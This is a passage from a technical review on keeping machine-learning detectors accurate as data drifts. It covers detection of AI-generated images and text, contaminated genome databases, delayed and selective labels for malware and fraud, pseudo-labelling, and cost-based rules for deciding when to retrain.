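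In *AI-GenBench*, accuracy fell most when the next group of generators contained Stable Diffusion, even though the detectors had already trained on an earlier latent diffusion model. Epstein and colleagues had found Stable Diffusion easy to recognise in the same situation. Much of the difference probably comes from the test images. *AI-GenBench* compresses, blurs and resizes them to imitate sharing on social media, which can weaken the traces generators leave, while Epstein and colleagues only cropped theirs. The difficult group also included DeepFloyd IF, which generates pixels directly instead of using a decoder.

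A detector does not need an update for every new generator. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) put 27 generators in order of release and updated its detector only when accuracy on new images fell below 90%. The detector had to learn 13 of the 27 generators.

The results for video are much worse. Fontana and colleagues trained small networks suitable for smartphones on a series of video and image datasets from 2018 onwards. The best incremental method reached an AUROC of 0.93 across the datasets, close to the 0.96 of full retraining. On datasets that had not yet appeared in the series, the average AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

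They conclude that every generator leaves a unique signature that doesn't carry over to others. That goes further than their evidence, because the datasets also differ in content, resolution and the kind of fake. The series moves from face swaps in video to whole images from Stable Diffusion, and its last two datasets both use Stable Diffusion 1.4. A detector may therefore fail on the next dataset because of a new kind of picture rather than a new generator.

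### More generators or more images

Park and Owens built a database of 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators to study whether a developer with a limited budget should collect more images from a few generators or a few images from many. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. All of these appear to be latent diffusion models, and many are variants of Stable Diffusion.

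In one experiment, the training set stayed at 100,000 AI images while the number of generators ranged from 3 to 3,333. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. The gain was largest for GANs and other designs that were not in the training data, so even small differences between similar generators helped the detector learn more general traces.

Another experiment varied the number of images. Performance began to level off at about 27,000 images, which is only 27 per generator when the images come from 1,000 generators. At every dataset size, images from 1,000 randomly chosen generators gave better results than images from ten popular ones.

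A detector trained on fewer generators can do as well if their designs vary more. A detector trained on 774,000 images from 19 varied generators detected images from commercial generators about as well as one trained on 1.9 million images from the 4,763 latent diffusion models, and a detector trained on both sets did better than either.

The number of generators in the training data is a poor predictor of accuracy by itself, though. In the same study, a detector trained on an older collection of 140 generators had 56% accuracy on new generators, while one trained on eight had 82%. The eight included Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which resemble many of the generators in the test. The two detectors also used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

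Park and Owens' detector was 89% accurate on 21 generators that it had not trained on. The test did not follow the generators' order of release, and several were variants of Stable Diffusion, so the result is weaker evidence than *AI-GenBench*'s of performance on future designs. They warn against using the detector to judge real cases because its error rate is still too high.

### Fakes collected from the internet

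Detectors do much worse on material that people actually share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a free detection service had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested publicly available detectors on this material, then trained them further on 60% of it and tested them on the rest. The table shows AUROCs for the public detector that did best in each medium after this training, and for the best commercial detector.

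| Medium | Public detector on its earlier test sets | On *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | After further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper reports that the AUROC of public detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores it lists imply a drop of about 41% for video. A detector that starts with an AUROC near 1 and loses half of it performs about as well as random guessing.

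New generators account for only part of the decline. Two video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, and further training reduced this gap to 5%. Detectors also had difficulty with background music, languages other than English, and videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Training on more examples from the latest generators would not fix these problems unless the examples also had these features.

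The test is probably harder than everyday use, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. But the audio scores may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The further training used material from the same year as the test, so the results don't show how long the improvement would last.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) followed detectors over a longer period without updating them. They took 10,866 images that X users had reported in Community Notes, the platform's fact-checking system, and that the researchers' software classified as AI-generated. They added an equal number of authentic images from the same years. A detector called RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Its false positive rate stayed at around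 30%, so by the end it was only slightly more likely to flag an AI image than a real one.

General-purpose AI models that can interpret images also declined, though somewhat less. Gemma 3 went from catching 82% of the AI images to 62%, but the researchers had used it to help label the images, so its scores may be too high. The study can't measure fakes that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect.

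### Language models released after training

Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most detailed test of how well text detectors work on new models. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each one. They then trained detectors on different selections of the rewrites and set the threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

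A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually recognised rewrites by the next one. For 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, it caught at least 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. But it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Once the detectors had also trained on the current model, the median across all 23 models was 99.3%.

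Leaving older models out of the training data was just as harmful. Detectors trained on any of three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A journal can't ignore those rewrites, because texts written with older models still circulate.

A journal could run a separate detector for each model and flag an abstract if any of them does, train one detector on all the models, or buy a commercial one. The table compares these options on Muse-Glimmer, the most recent model in the study. The commercial detector is Pangram 3.3.2, which a major AI conference used to screen submissions in 2026.

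| Method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

The separate detectors produce more false alarms than the single detector because each one adds another chance of error, as each added face does in a database search. If their errors were independent, 23 detectors with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of human abstracts. The actual rate was lower because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. With thresholds strict enough to match the single detector's false alarm rate, they missed about one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

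The single detector, which covered many models, missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on examples of them. It still missed 37.9% when the researchers trained it on all the available rewrites, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the misses. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97.4%. Covering many models therefore made it harder to recognise a model with an unusual vocabulary.

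Retraining also helped with mathematical text, but detection rates recovered less. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector that caught 27% of proofs written by GPT-6 Astra and 43% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which was in its training data. After retraining with 1,150 added passages from the two models, about 1.5% of the training set, it caught 65% and 59%. It flagged none of the human passages in these tests before or after retraining. Pangram 4, a newer version of the commercial detector, labelled only 11% of the GPT-6 Astra proofs as fully or partly AI-written.

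### Can detectors keep pace?

One view is that developers can keep pace by adding each new generator to the database. The opposing view is that AI output is becoming more like human work, so there is less and less for a detector to find. The second view is correct in the limit. Suppose half of the texts are human and half are AI-written, and let V be half the sum, over all possible texts, of the difference between their probabilities under the two sources. The best possible accuracy is then

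(1 + V)/2.

The best possible detector is right 95% of the time if V is 0.9 and 55% of the time if V is 0.1. Its remaining errors come from overlap between the classes, so a larger database can't reduce them.

A detector may score lower on new generators because it has not learned their traces, so falling scores do not show that V is shrinking. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested the detector B-Free on successive versions of Midjourney. Its accuracy was 98.5% on version 5 and 77.0% on version 7. After retraining on a different collection that included neither version, it scored 95.9% on version 5 and 89.5% on version 7. Another detector, PatchCraft, did better on version 7 than on version 5.

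A fairer test uses detectors trained on the newest generator. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, such detectors caught a median of 99.9% of each model's rewrites, so the models still left clear traces in 2026. Pangram's misses were not significantly related to the models' release dates, and it caught GPT-5 most often. *LLMTrace* (2025) found newer language models easier to detect, but attributes this to its training data, which was closer to the newer models than to the older ones.

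In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether stories were written by humans or AI. They did about as well on stories written after their training ended as on older fiction, which is further evidence that the difference between human and AI writing persists. The same two models wrote the AI stories, so the study did not test detection of text from future generators.

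These results mostly concern complete, unedited texts. If an author uses AI for only a few sentences, or rewrites its output, V is smaller and the detector has less evidence to use. AI-generated proofs may also be harder to detect because mathematical conventions leave less choice of words, although *SnapJudge* added too few examples to tell whether its detector had reached the limit.

For unedited text, the delay in updating a detector is a more immediate problem than disappearing traces. Developers can shorten the delay by checking a new model's vocabulary as soon as they have a sample of its output. Of the models Nakajima and Mizuno tested, detectors trained on past models mostly missed only GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which also had the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from their companies' earlier models.

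## Wrong, late and selectively collected labels

Developers who generate their own AI texts know the label of every example. Most other developers have to determine the label after a case arrives, and it may be wrong or come too late to help. They may also investigate only the cases their detector flagged, so the AI texts it missed never enter the reference database with the correct label.

### Foreign DNA in reference genomes

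A genome in a public database should contain DNA from only one organism. But DNA from laboratory materials, staff or other samples can get into the sample being sequenced, and the software that assembles the genome from short fragments sometimes includes it. The database then stores that DNA under the wrong organism's name.

Suppose a laboratory uses Kraken to look for infections in a patient's blood, and a bacterial genome in its database contains a stretch of human DNA. If the database contains only microbes, Kraken assigns human reads from that stretch to the bacterium, which the patient may not have. If the database also contains the human genome, the stretch matches both organisms, and Kraken can assign those reads only to a very broad group that includes both.

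Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) measured the problem in *Terminating contamination* by comparing the genomes in two public databases with one another. They divided life into five broad groups, including animals, plants and fungi, and looked for stretches of at least 100 letters that were at least 90% identical in organisms from different groups. Such matches very rarely occur naturally, so when a short fragment of one genome matched a much longer piece of another, they counted the short one as contamination.

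Researchers found 114,035 contaminated sequences in RefSeq, or 0.34% of its entries, and 2,161,746 in the larger and less strictly filtered GenBank, or 0.54%. Even well-studied genomes were contaminated. About 18,000 letters in an alternative version of part of human chromosome 10 came from a bacterium, and the reference genome of the worm *C. elegans* contained about 4,000 letters of *E. coli*. Such errors also spread to other databases. Annotation software had translated one piece of sheep DNA into 185 nearly identical "bacterial" proteins.

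These counts are probably too low because the method can't detect contamination within a group. It treats all bacteria as one group, so it would miss DNA from one bacterium in the genome of another. Such errors matter a great deal to a laboratory that needs to tell bacteria apart.

*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* describes an April 2023 screen of GenBank that found suspected contamination in 1.30% of sequences. The 2020 screen used different methods, so its lower figure doesn't mean that contamination more than doubled in between. Within the 2023 screen, the contaminated share of the database stayed steady over the years, so the total amount of contamination grew as the database did. For a matching classifier, the total matters as well as the share, as with chance matches in face searches.

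Correcting the labels can help a lot. De Santiago, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Gaps and Errors in Reference Databases Impede Ecologically Meaningful Taxonomy Assignments*, tested this on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. They took 338 DNA sequences from worms that specialists had identified under the microscope, kept them out of the database, and tried to identify them with several versions of it. For one version, they corrected the names of the nematode entries and removed 34 whose classifications mixed different groups. For another, they also added 567 marine sequences, which brought in 60 new genera.

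They report that correcting names and filling gaps greatly improved identification. How much the corrections helped depended on the classifier. Searching for the single closest entry was often the most accurate way to identify the genus, but a naive Bayes classifier, the type of model behind NBC++, did about as well once the names were correct.

### Antivirus verdicts that change

Malware researchers often get their labels from VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus products. The products often disagree, and *Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal leaves users to decide what the results mean. In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used the site and found that they combined the verdicts in various ways.

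A common method is to label a file malicious if at least a fixed number of antivirus products flag it. If that number is four, new malware that only two products recognise on its first day enters the database as harmless. Nine products might recognise it a month later, but the old label stays unless someone checks again. A label can also change for reasons unrelated to the file. If exactly four products flag a file and VirusTotal drops one of them, the file's label changes to harmless.

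Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied such changes in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, collecting daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files for over a year. Amalapuram and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels took from weeks to several months to settle. This delay affects the most evasive malware most. A company that labelled EMBER2024's evasive files on the day they arrived would have stored every one as harmless.

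Amalapuram and colleagues also tested how much wrong labels harm a detector that replays stored examples. They flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels at random, and either stored the files immediately or waited before storing them and retraining. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for malware on APIGraph, averaged over the later months. With no flipped labels, the score was 0.930.

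| Labels flipped | Stored at once | Stored after 1 month | Stored after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| 40% | 0.455 | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| 80% | 0.087 | 0.877 | 0.806 |

Waiting helps only if the labels improve in the meantime, and the experiment assumes that they do. The near-complete recovery at 80% suggests that the simulated labels were right by the time the detector stored them, but real labels may still be wrong after a month.

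Flipping labels lowered the score less on Windows malware. In a version of the test with fewer initial labels, the score on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files, fell only from 0.779 with 10% of labels flipped to 0.647 with 80% flipped. This is probably partly because malware makes up about 43% of BODMAS but only 10% of APIGraph. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, as in APIGraph, flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves 90 malicious apps correctly labelled and 90 harmless ones labelled malicious, so half of the apps labelled malicious are actually harmless. In BODMAS, the same error rate would mean that only about 13% of the files labelled malicious are harmless.

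### The cost of waiting for a label

Label delay is the time between seeing an input and learning its true label. Suppose a malicious file reaches a company on 3 January, the company's detector lets it through, and an analyst labels it 48 days later, on 20 February. The company retrains the detector on 1 March. If every label takes 48 days, the newest examples in the training data arrived on 12 January. The company uses this version until the end of March, when its newest training example is 78 days old.

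The calculation for a drifting average shows what this costs. An estimate from the last w months of data lags by w/2 months, and a label delay of L months adds L to the lag, so the squared error becomes

s²/(mw) + d²(w/2 + L)².

With the same numbers as before (s = 1, m = 100 and d = 0.02), a two-month delay raises the lowest possible error from 0.004 to 0.008. It also shortens the best window from 3.7 months to 2.7, because old data is more harmful when even the newest data is out of date.

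In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied how late labels arrived in experiments on four image collections, with the images presented in order of date. At each step, a network classified 64 or 128 new images, then trained on stored examples and on images from an earlier step whose labels had just arrived. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost compared with one that received every label immediately.

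| Task | Delay of 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a photo was taken | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Recognising landmarks | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Satellite images | about 3 | about 5 | about 7 |
| Yearbook portraits | 5.0 | 20.5 | 34.0 |

For photo locations and landmarks, the first ten steps of delay caused at least half of the loss. Part of this loss may come from the order of the images rather than from drift. Images of the same class often arrive in bursts, so a network that gets its labels immediately can do well by guessing that the next image belongs to the same class as the last few. A short delay removes that advantage. The loss was far larger for the yearbook collection because it is much smaller, and a delay of 100 steps covers about a third of it.

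Training more at each step did not solve the problem. With small exceptions, 12 existing methods that also learn from the unlabelled images did no better than training on the late labels alone with the same amount of computation.

A simpler method worked better. Csaba and colleagues trained the network on stored examples that looked most like the newest unlabelled images, rather than on the latest labelled batch. This recovered 87% to 100% of the loss for landmarks and 16% to 33% for photo locations, but almost nothing for the yearbooks, where fashions changed and the old portraits were a poor guide to the new ones.

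Waiting can make labels more accurate but also makes them older, so a company has to balance accuracy against age. In the test with flipped labels, storing files after one month gave better results than storing them after 11 months, presumably because the labels were already correct by then.

### When only flagged cases get checked

Many companies investigate only the cases their detector flags. A bank, for example, may send the payments its detector flags to its fraud team and record all others as legitimate. A fraud that the detector misses then enters the database labelled as legitimate. This is called selective labelling, and it can make a detector appear to improve when its performance is declining.

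Suppose a bank processes 100 fraudulent payments a month. Its first detector catches 80 and misses 20, which the bank stores as legitimate. The next version trains on those labels and gives lower fraud scores to similar frauds, so it misses more of them, and the process repeats.

| Version | Frauds caught | False alarms | Measured accuracy | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 98.8% | 80% |
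| 2 | 60 | 40 | 99.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

The only errors the bank can see are false alarms, so its measured accuracy rises as the detector flags fewer payments. Precision also rises, from 40% to 80%. The measured detection rate is always 100%, because the only frauds on record are the ones the detector caught. Customers report some missed frauds, so a real bank would probably notice the problem sooner, but frauds that no victim notices would still be missing from its records.

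Random checks can correct this. Version 3 leaves 9,950 payments unflagged, including 60 frauds. If the fraud team investigates 500 of these payments at random, it will find about three frauds. Each checked payment represents 19.9 unflagged ones, so the bank can estimate that the detector missed about 60 frauds and catches 40 out of 100. This estimate is rough, because the team could easily find one fraud or five.

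The same 500 checks find more frauds if the bank concentrates them on payments that score just below the threshold. Suppose 500 payments are in that range, including 40 of the missed frauds. If the team checks a random 250 of those payments and 250 of the other 9,450, it will find about 20 frauds instead of three, so the next version will have many more missed frauds to learn from.

The sample no longer represents all payments, but reweighting can correct for that. The bank gives each checked payment a weight of

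1 / (probability that the team would check it),

which is 2 for payments just below the threshold and 37.8 for the rest. It can use these weights both to estimate the detection rate and to train the next version. For flagged payments, which the team always checks, the weight is 1. Reweighting fails if some kinds of payment have no chance of a check, since no weight can make up for examples that aren't there.

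### Choosing which cases to label

Checking cases at random gives a fair estimate of a detector's accuracy, but it can be an inefficient way to collect training data. If 90% of apps are harmless and easy to recognise, most labels will do little to improve the detector. Active learning uses the detector's scores to help choose which cases an expert labels. The simplest version picks the cases with the least certain scores, such as those near 0.5.

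Alam and colleagues compared several approaches with a budget of 50 labels a month. This is less than a day's work for an analyst, who can handle about 80 files a day according to Amalapuram and colleagues. One approach, from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* by Chen and colleagues, trains a neural network to place apps from the same malware family close together, then requests labels for the apps that fit this arrangement worst. Alam and colleagues report that this line of work has reduced labelling effort by up to a factor of eight. The table shows F1 scores.

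| Detector and choice of labels | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 50 random apps | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' network, 50 selected apps | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| XGBoost, 50 least certain apps | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| XGBoost, 50 least certain apps plus its own predictions | 81.7% | 89.4% |

Choosing well which apps to label improved XGBoost by 19 points on Drebin and 9.5 on APIGraph, without using more labels. The gain on Drebin may be exaggerated. In another of the study's tests, XGBoost scored only 68.3% on Drebin when retrained on the true labels of all the apps. Fifty labels a month can't contain more information than all of them, so the two tests probably differed in other ways, such as the model's settings.

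Choosing which samples to label helped much less when sorting Windows malware from EMBER into families. Without new labels, XGBoost had an F1 score of 62.4%. Labeling 50 random samples a month raised it to 78.0%, and labeling the 50 the model was least certain about raised it to 78.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from having some recent labels.

Selecting files by uncertainty can also work poorly. When Amalapuram and colleagues selected the files least like their stored examples, most were harmless, and the detector became biased towards calling files harmless. They got better results by selecting files close to the stored examples, half for their similarity to malware and half for their similarity to harmless files.

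### Learning from unlabelled files

That selection rule is part of SEED, a method for companies whose initial data is also only partly labelled. SEED is semi-supervised, so it learns from both labelled and unlabelled files. For each unlabelled file, it looks for a very similar labelled one and trains the network to produce the same output for both. If no labelled file is similar enough, it leaves the unlabelled file out.

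Amalapuram and colleagues tested SEED with labels for 20% of the files in the initial period and a fixed number of new labels each month. For comparison, they ran Chen and colleagues' method both with the same 20% and with all the initial labels. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve for malware in the later months.

| Dataset | New labels a month | SEED, 20% of initial labels | Chen and colleagues, 20% | Chen and colleagues, all |
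|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 50 | 0.793 | 0.532 | 0.784 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 250 | 0.810 | 0.571 | 0.772 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50 | 0.839 | 0.536 | 0.807 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 250 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.907 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 50 | 0.915 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 250 | 0.944 | 0.963 | 0.965 |

SEED did much better than Chen and colleagues' method on BODMAS when both had few initial labels, and on AndroZoo when new labels were also scarce. It did slightly worse on APIGraph, whose features group similar Android functions together. The researchers think this grouping helps Chen and colleagues' method recognise related malware even with few labels.

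On BODMAS, five times as many new labels changed SEED's score by only 0.017, less than the variation between runs. Labelling more of the initial data had a larger effect. With 50 new labels a month, raising the labelled share of that data from 5% to 40% improved the score from 0.718 to 0.809. A company with a small budget may therefore gain more from labelling some of its old files than from labelling more new ones each month.

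### Training on the model's own predictions

The easiest labels to obtain are the detector's own. In pseudo-labelling, the detector classifies new files, and its high-confidence predictions enter the training data as if they were true labels. This can work when drift is gradual, because most predictions are correct when the new files differ only slightly from the old ones. Training on them then helps the detector adapt a little to the next month's files.

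Errors can reinforce themselves when a detector's confident answers become labels in its own database. Suppose a new kind of harmless banking app appears and the detector gives it a malware score of 0.8. If the cutoff for a confident answer is 0.7, these apps enter the database as malware. The next version trains on them and gives similar apps 0.9, so even more of them pass the cutoff. Nothing in the process can reveal the mistake, because the only labels available for comparison are the detector's own earlier answers.

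Alam and colleagues tested an existing method called Adaptive Random Forest on EMBER. After learning from its own predictions month after month, it wrongly flagged an average of 91.8% of harmless files. On a set of PDF files, the same method missed 80% of the malware.

Their own method, ADAPT, has several safeguards. It uses separate confidence cutoffs for malicious and harmless files, and adjusts each one every month to

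λ · (average confidence this month) + (1 − λ) · (original cutoff),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, an original cutoff of 0.70 and an average confidence of 0.80, the new cutoff is 0.75. If drift makes the detector less certain and its average confidence falls to 0.66, the cutoff falls to 0.68, so the detector can still learn from the changed files.

ADAPT also trains on altered copies of files, created by replacing some of their features with those of other files in the same class. To prevent overconfidence, it adds mixtures of two files and mixes their labels in the same proportions. For example, a mixture of 70% of a malicious file and 30% of a harmless one gets the label 0.7.

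The table shows XGBoost's F1 scores when it received no new labels after initial training, with and without ADAPT, and when it was retrained on the true labels.

| Dataset | Never updated | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| APIGraph | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| BODMAS | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| EMBER | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF files | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

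On the two Android datasets, where drift was strongest, ADAPT recovered about half of the loss from having no new labels in one case and about a third in the other. On EMBER, it scored slightly higher than the version with true labels, probably because that version did not use the altered and blended files.

On APIGraph, the original cutoffs required a confidence of at least 0.96 to label a file harmless, but only 0.63 to 0.70 to label it malware. Alam and colleagues justify the gap on the grounds that makers of harmless apps, unlike malware authors, have no reason to disguise their files. The low malware cutoff lets the detector learn from new malware that it identifies with only moderate confidence, but it also mislabels more harmless apps as malware.

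These errors became more common over time, especially after four years. On APIGraph, XGBoost's false positive rate was 0.97% without updates and 2.26% with ADAPT, although it missed far less malware with ADAPT. Pseudo-labels are therefore better suited to use while waiting for real labels than to replacing them for years.

Combining the two approaches has a similar drawback. Adding ADAPT to 50 expert labels a month raised the F1 score on APIGraph by only 0.7 points. The share of missed malware fell from 15.8% to 9.6%, but the false positive rate more than doubled, from 0.36% to 0.79%. Attackers can also corrupt training data by submitting files designed to make the detector learn the wrong patterns.

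### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In medicine, a correctly recorded label can still mislead the next version of a model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn doctors about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Without early treatment, 60 of the hospital's 1,000 patients a year would deteriorate. The model warns about 100 patients, including 50 of those 60. Doctors treat all 100 early, which keeps 30 of those 50 from deteriorating.

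| | Without early treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Warned patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Precision of the warnings | 50% | 20% |
| Share of cases with a warning | 83% | 67% |

The model seems to have got worse only because its warnings helped doctors prevent deterioration. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the new version estimates a 20% risk for patients with the same warning signs. That is below the 30% warning threshold, so doctors are no longer warned about these patients and don't treat them early, and 50 of them deteriorate the following year.

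Keeping older records delays this problem without solving it. Suppose the hospital trains on one year of records from before it introduced the model and one year from after. The average recorded risk is then 35%, and the warnings continue. Each additional year of successful warnings lowers the average, and once the database includes three years of them, the average is 27.5%, below the threshold. Here, a growing database makes the model worse even though every entry is accurate.

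Random checks solved the bank's problem because an investigator can find out whether a past payment was fraudulent, but nobody can find out whether a treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment. The hospital can record which patients received early treatment and estimate their untreated risk from similar patients who did not. This becomes difficult if doctors treat everyone the model warns about, because few similar untreated patients remain. Withholding some warnings at random would leave more patients untreated for comparison, but it would be hard to justify when the treatment is known to work.

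## When to retrain, and how to check the new version

A company with usable new labels has to decide whether they justify a new version of its detector. Retraining takes computing, expert time and testing, and every release can introduce new errors, but waiting reduces accuracy if the data is drifting. The company can retrain at a fixed interval, such as monthly, or when a measure of drift or error crosses a limit, or when the estimated cost of the old model's errors exceeds the cost of replacing it.

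### A simple rule for the interval

Suppose the error rate grows by g in each period after training, and the company retrains every τ periods. The extra error then averages gτ/2. Let a be the cost of a retrain in units of error, so that a retrain costs as much as getting a share a of one period's cases wrong. Spread over τ periods, that is a/τ per period. The total,

gτ/2 + a/τ,

is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

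τ = √(2a/g).

A company that classifies 10,000 files a month and loses $10 on each error would lose $100,000 a month if it got every file wrong. If a retrain costs $50,000, including labels and testing, then a = 0.5. If the error rate rises by one percentage point a month, then g = 0.01 and the best interval is √100, or 10 months.

| Months between retrains | Monthly cost of extra errors | Monthly cost of retraining | Total |
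|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $50,000 | $50,500 |
| 5 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 40 | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 |

Retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates of a and g are good enough. Drift four times as fast only halves the best interval. If the error grows steadily, a label delay adds the same error at every interval, so it doesn't change the best one.

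At the best interval, the extra errors since the last retrain add up to gτ²/2, which equals a. The company can therefore keep a running total of the extra errors and retrain when they have cost as much as a retrain would. With this rule, the company doesn't need to know g in advance, and it retrains sooner if drift speeds up. But extra errors are those beyond the number a newly trained model would make, so the company has to estimate how well such a model would do.

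Malware results suggest retraining fairly often. Minnei and colleagues found that a detector they never updated caught, on average, 30 percentage points less malware than one they retrained every month. If that gap opened steadily over about a year, the share of malware that the old detector missed grew by roughly five points a month. At that rate, monthly retraining is best if a retrain costs as much as missing 2.5% of one month's malware, and quarterly retraining is best if it costs as much as missing 22.5%. The true rate of decay is probably lower, because the retrained detector also had more data. A detector trained on a full year of files, like that of Joyce and colleagues, may also stay accurate for longer.

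### Deciding by cost

A drift alarm doesn't show that retraining is worth the money. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio apartment prices change, the firm's price model is out of date, but retraining it would hardly improve the answers customers receive.

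Their algorithm, CARA, estimates the cost of keeping a model from its errors on newly labelled cases, and gives more weight to cases that resemble the inputs now waiting for an answer. For an input q, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ similarity(q, x) · loss(x),

where the sum runs over the n labelled cases x. CARA subtracts the same figure for the data the model trained on, so that cases which were always difficult don't trigger a retrain. One version retrains when the result passes a threshold, another when a running total does, and a third at a fixed interval. Each uses the setting that would have cost least on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that CARA was more accurate than standard drift detectors on real data while retraining less often.

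Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the task stays about equally difficult and the data changes little. It also never revises its settings as new results come in. They instead try to forecast how accurate current and future models will be. For a plan that covers T periods, they define the total cost as

a · (number of retrains) + Σ E(r(t), t),

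where r(t) is the period in which the model in use at time t was trained, and E(i, t) is the error rate of the model from period i on the data of period t. Each E(i, t) is 1 minus a cell of the accuracy table, so the company pays a to move to a newer row.

The method estimates the unknown future cells with a linear regression on the training period, the testing period, the gap between them and the latest shift in the inputs. Seven past periods give only 21 cells to learn from, too few for a more elaborate model. Each forecast is a range of likely values. The method calculates a pessimistic total cost for retraining now and another for keeping the old model, each high enough that the actual cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding it. It then chooses the option with the lower total.

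Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error, on any period's data, between models trained in consecutive periods. The best number of retrains is then at most

T − √(a/L).

After r retrains, another one can help in at most T − r periods, by at most L(T − r) in each, so it saves at most L(T − r)². It isn't worthwhile if that is less than a. With T = 8, a = 0.5 and L = 0.02, a fourth retrain would save at most 0.02 × 5² = 0.5, which is no more than a, so the company should retrain at most three times.

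The best number of retrains can be much lower. If the error rate grows by 0.02 each period after training, a company that never retrains accumulates 0.02 + 0.04 + … + 0.16, or 0.72, of extra error over the eight periods. One retrain halfway through reduces this to 0.32, but the 0.40 saved is less than the retraining cost of 0.5, so the company should not retrain at all. On one of Regol and colleagues' artificial datasets, retraining stopped being worthwhile at a cost of about 0.5, but the formula could rule it out only at costs above 0.96.

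The forecasting method was tested on two artificial and five real datasets, with seven past periods and eight in which to make decisions. The table shows how much more each method cost than the best schedule in hindsight, over a range of retraining costs. For the drift detectors and CARA, it gives the result of the best of several versions on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best drift detector | Best version of CARA | Forecasting |
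|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| Flight delays | 18% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Fake restaurant and hotel reviews | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Top-rated game reviews | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Animals in wildlife photos | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Artificial, inputs change | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Artificial, correct labels change | 20% | 16% | 7% |

Forecasting had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, though its lead on the fake reviews was negligible. It retrained too rarely when the cost of retraining was low. On electricity prices with a = 0.1, the perfect schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy, while forecasting retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. The threshold version of CARA hardly retrained at all and reached 66%.

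These experiments provide little evidence about a growing database. Each batch contained only new examples, except for the wildlife photos, where consecutive batches overlapped by half. Retraining helped because the data was newer, not because there was more of it.

### When a fixed schedule is enough

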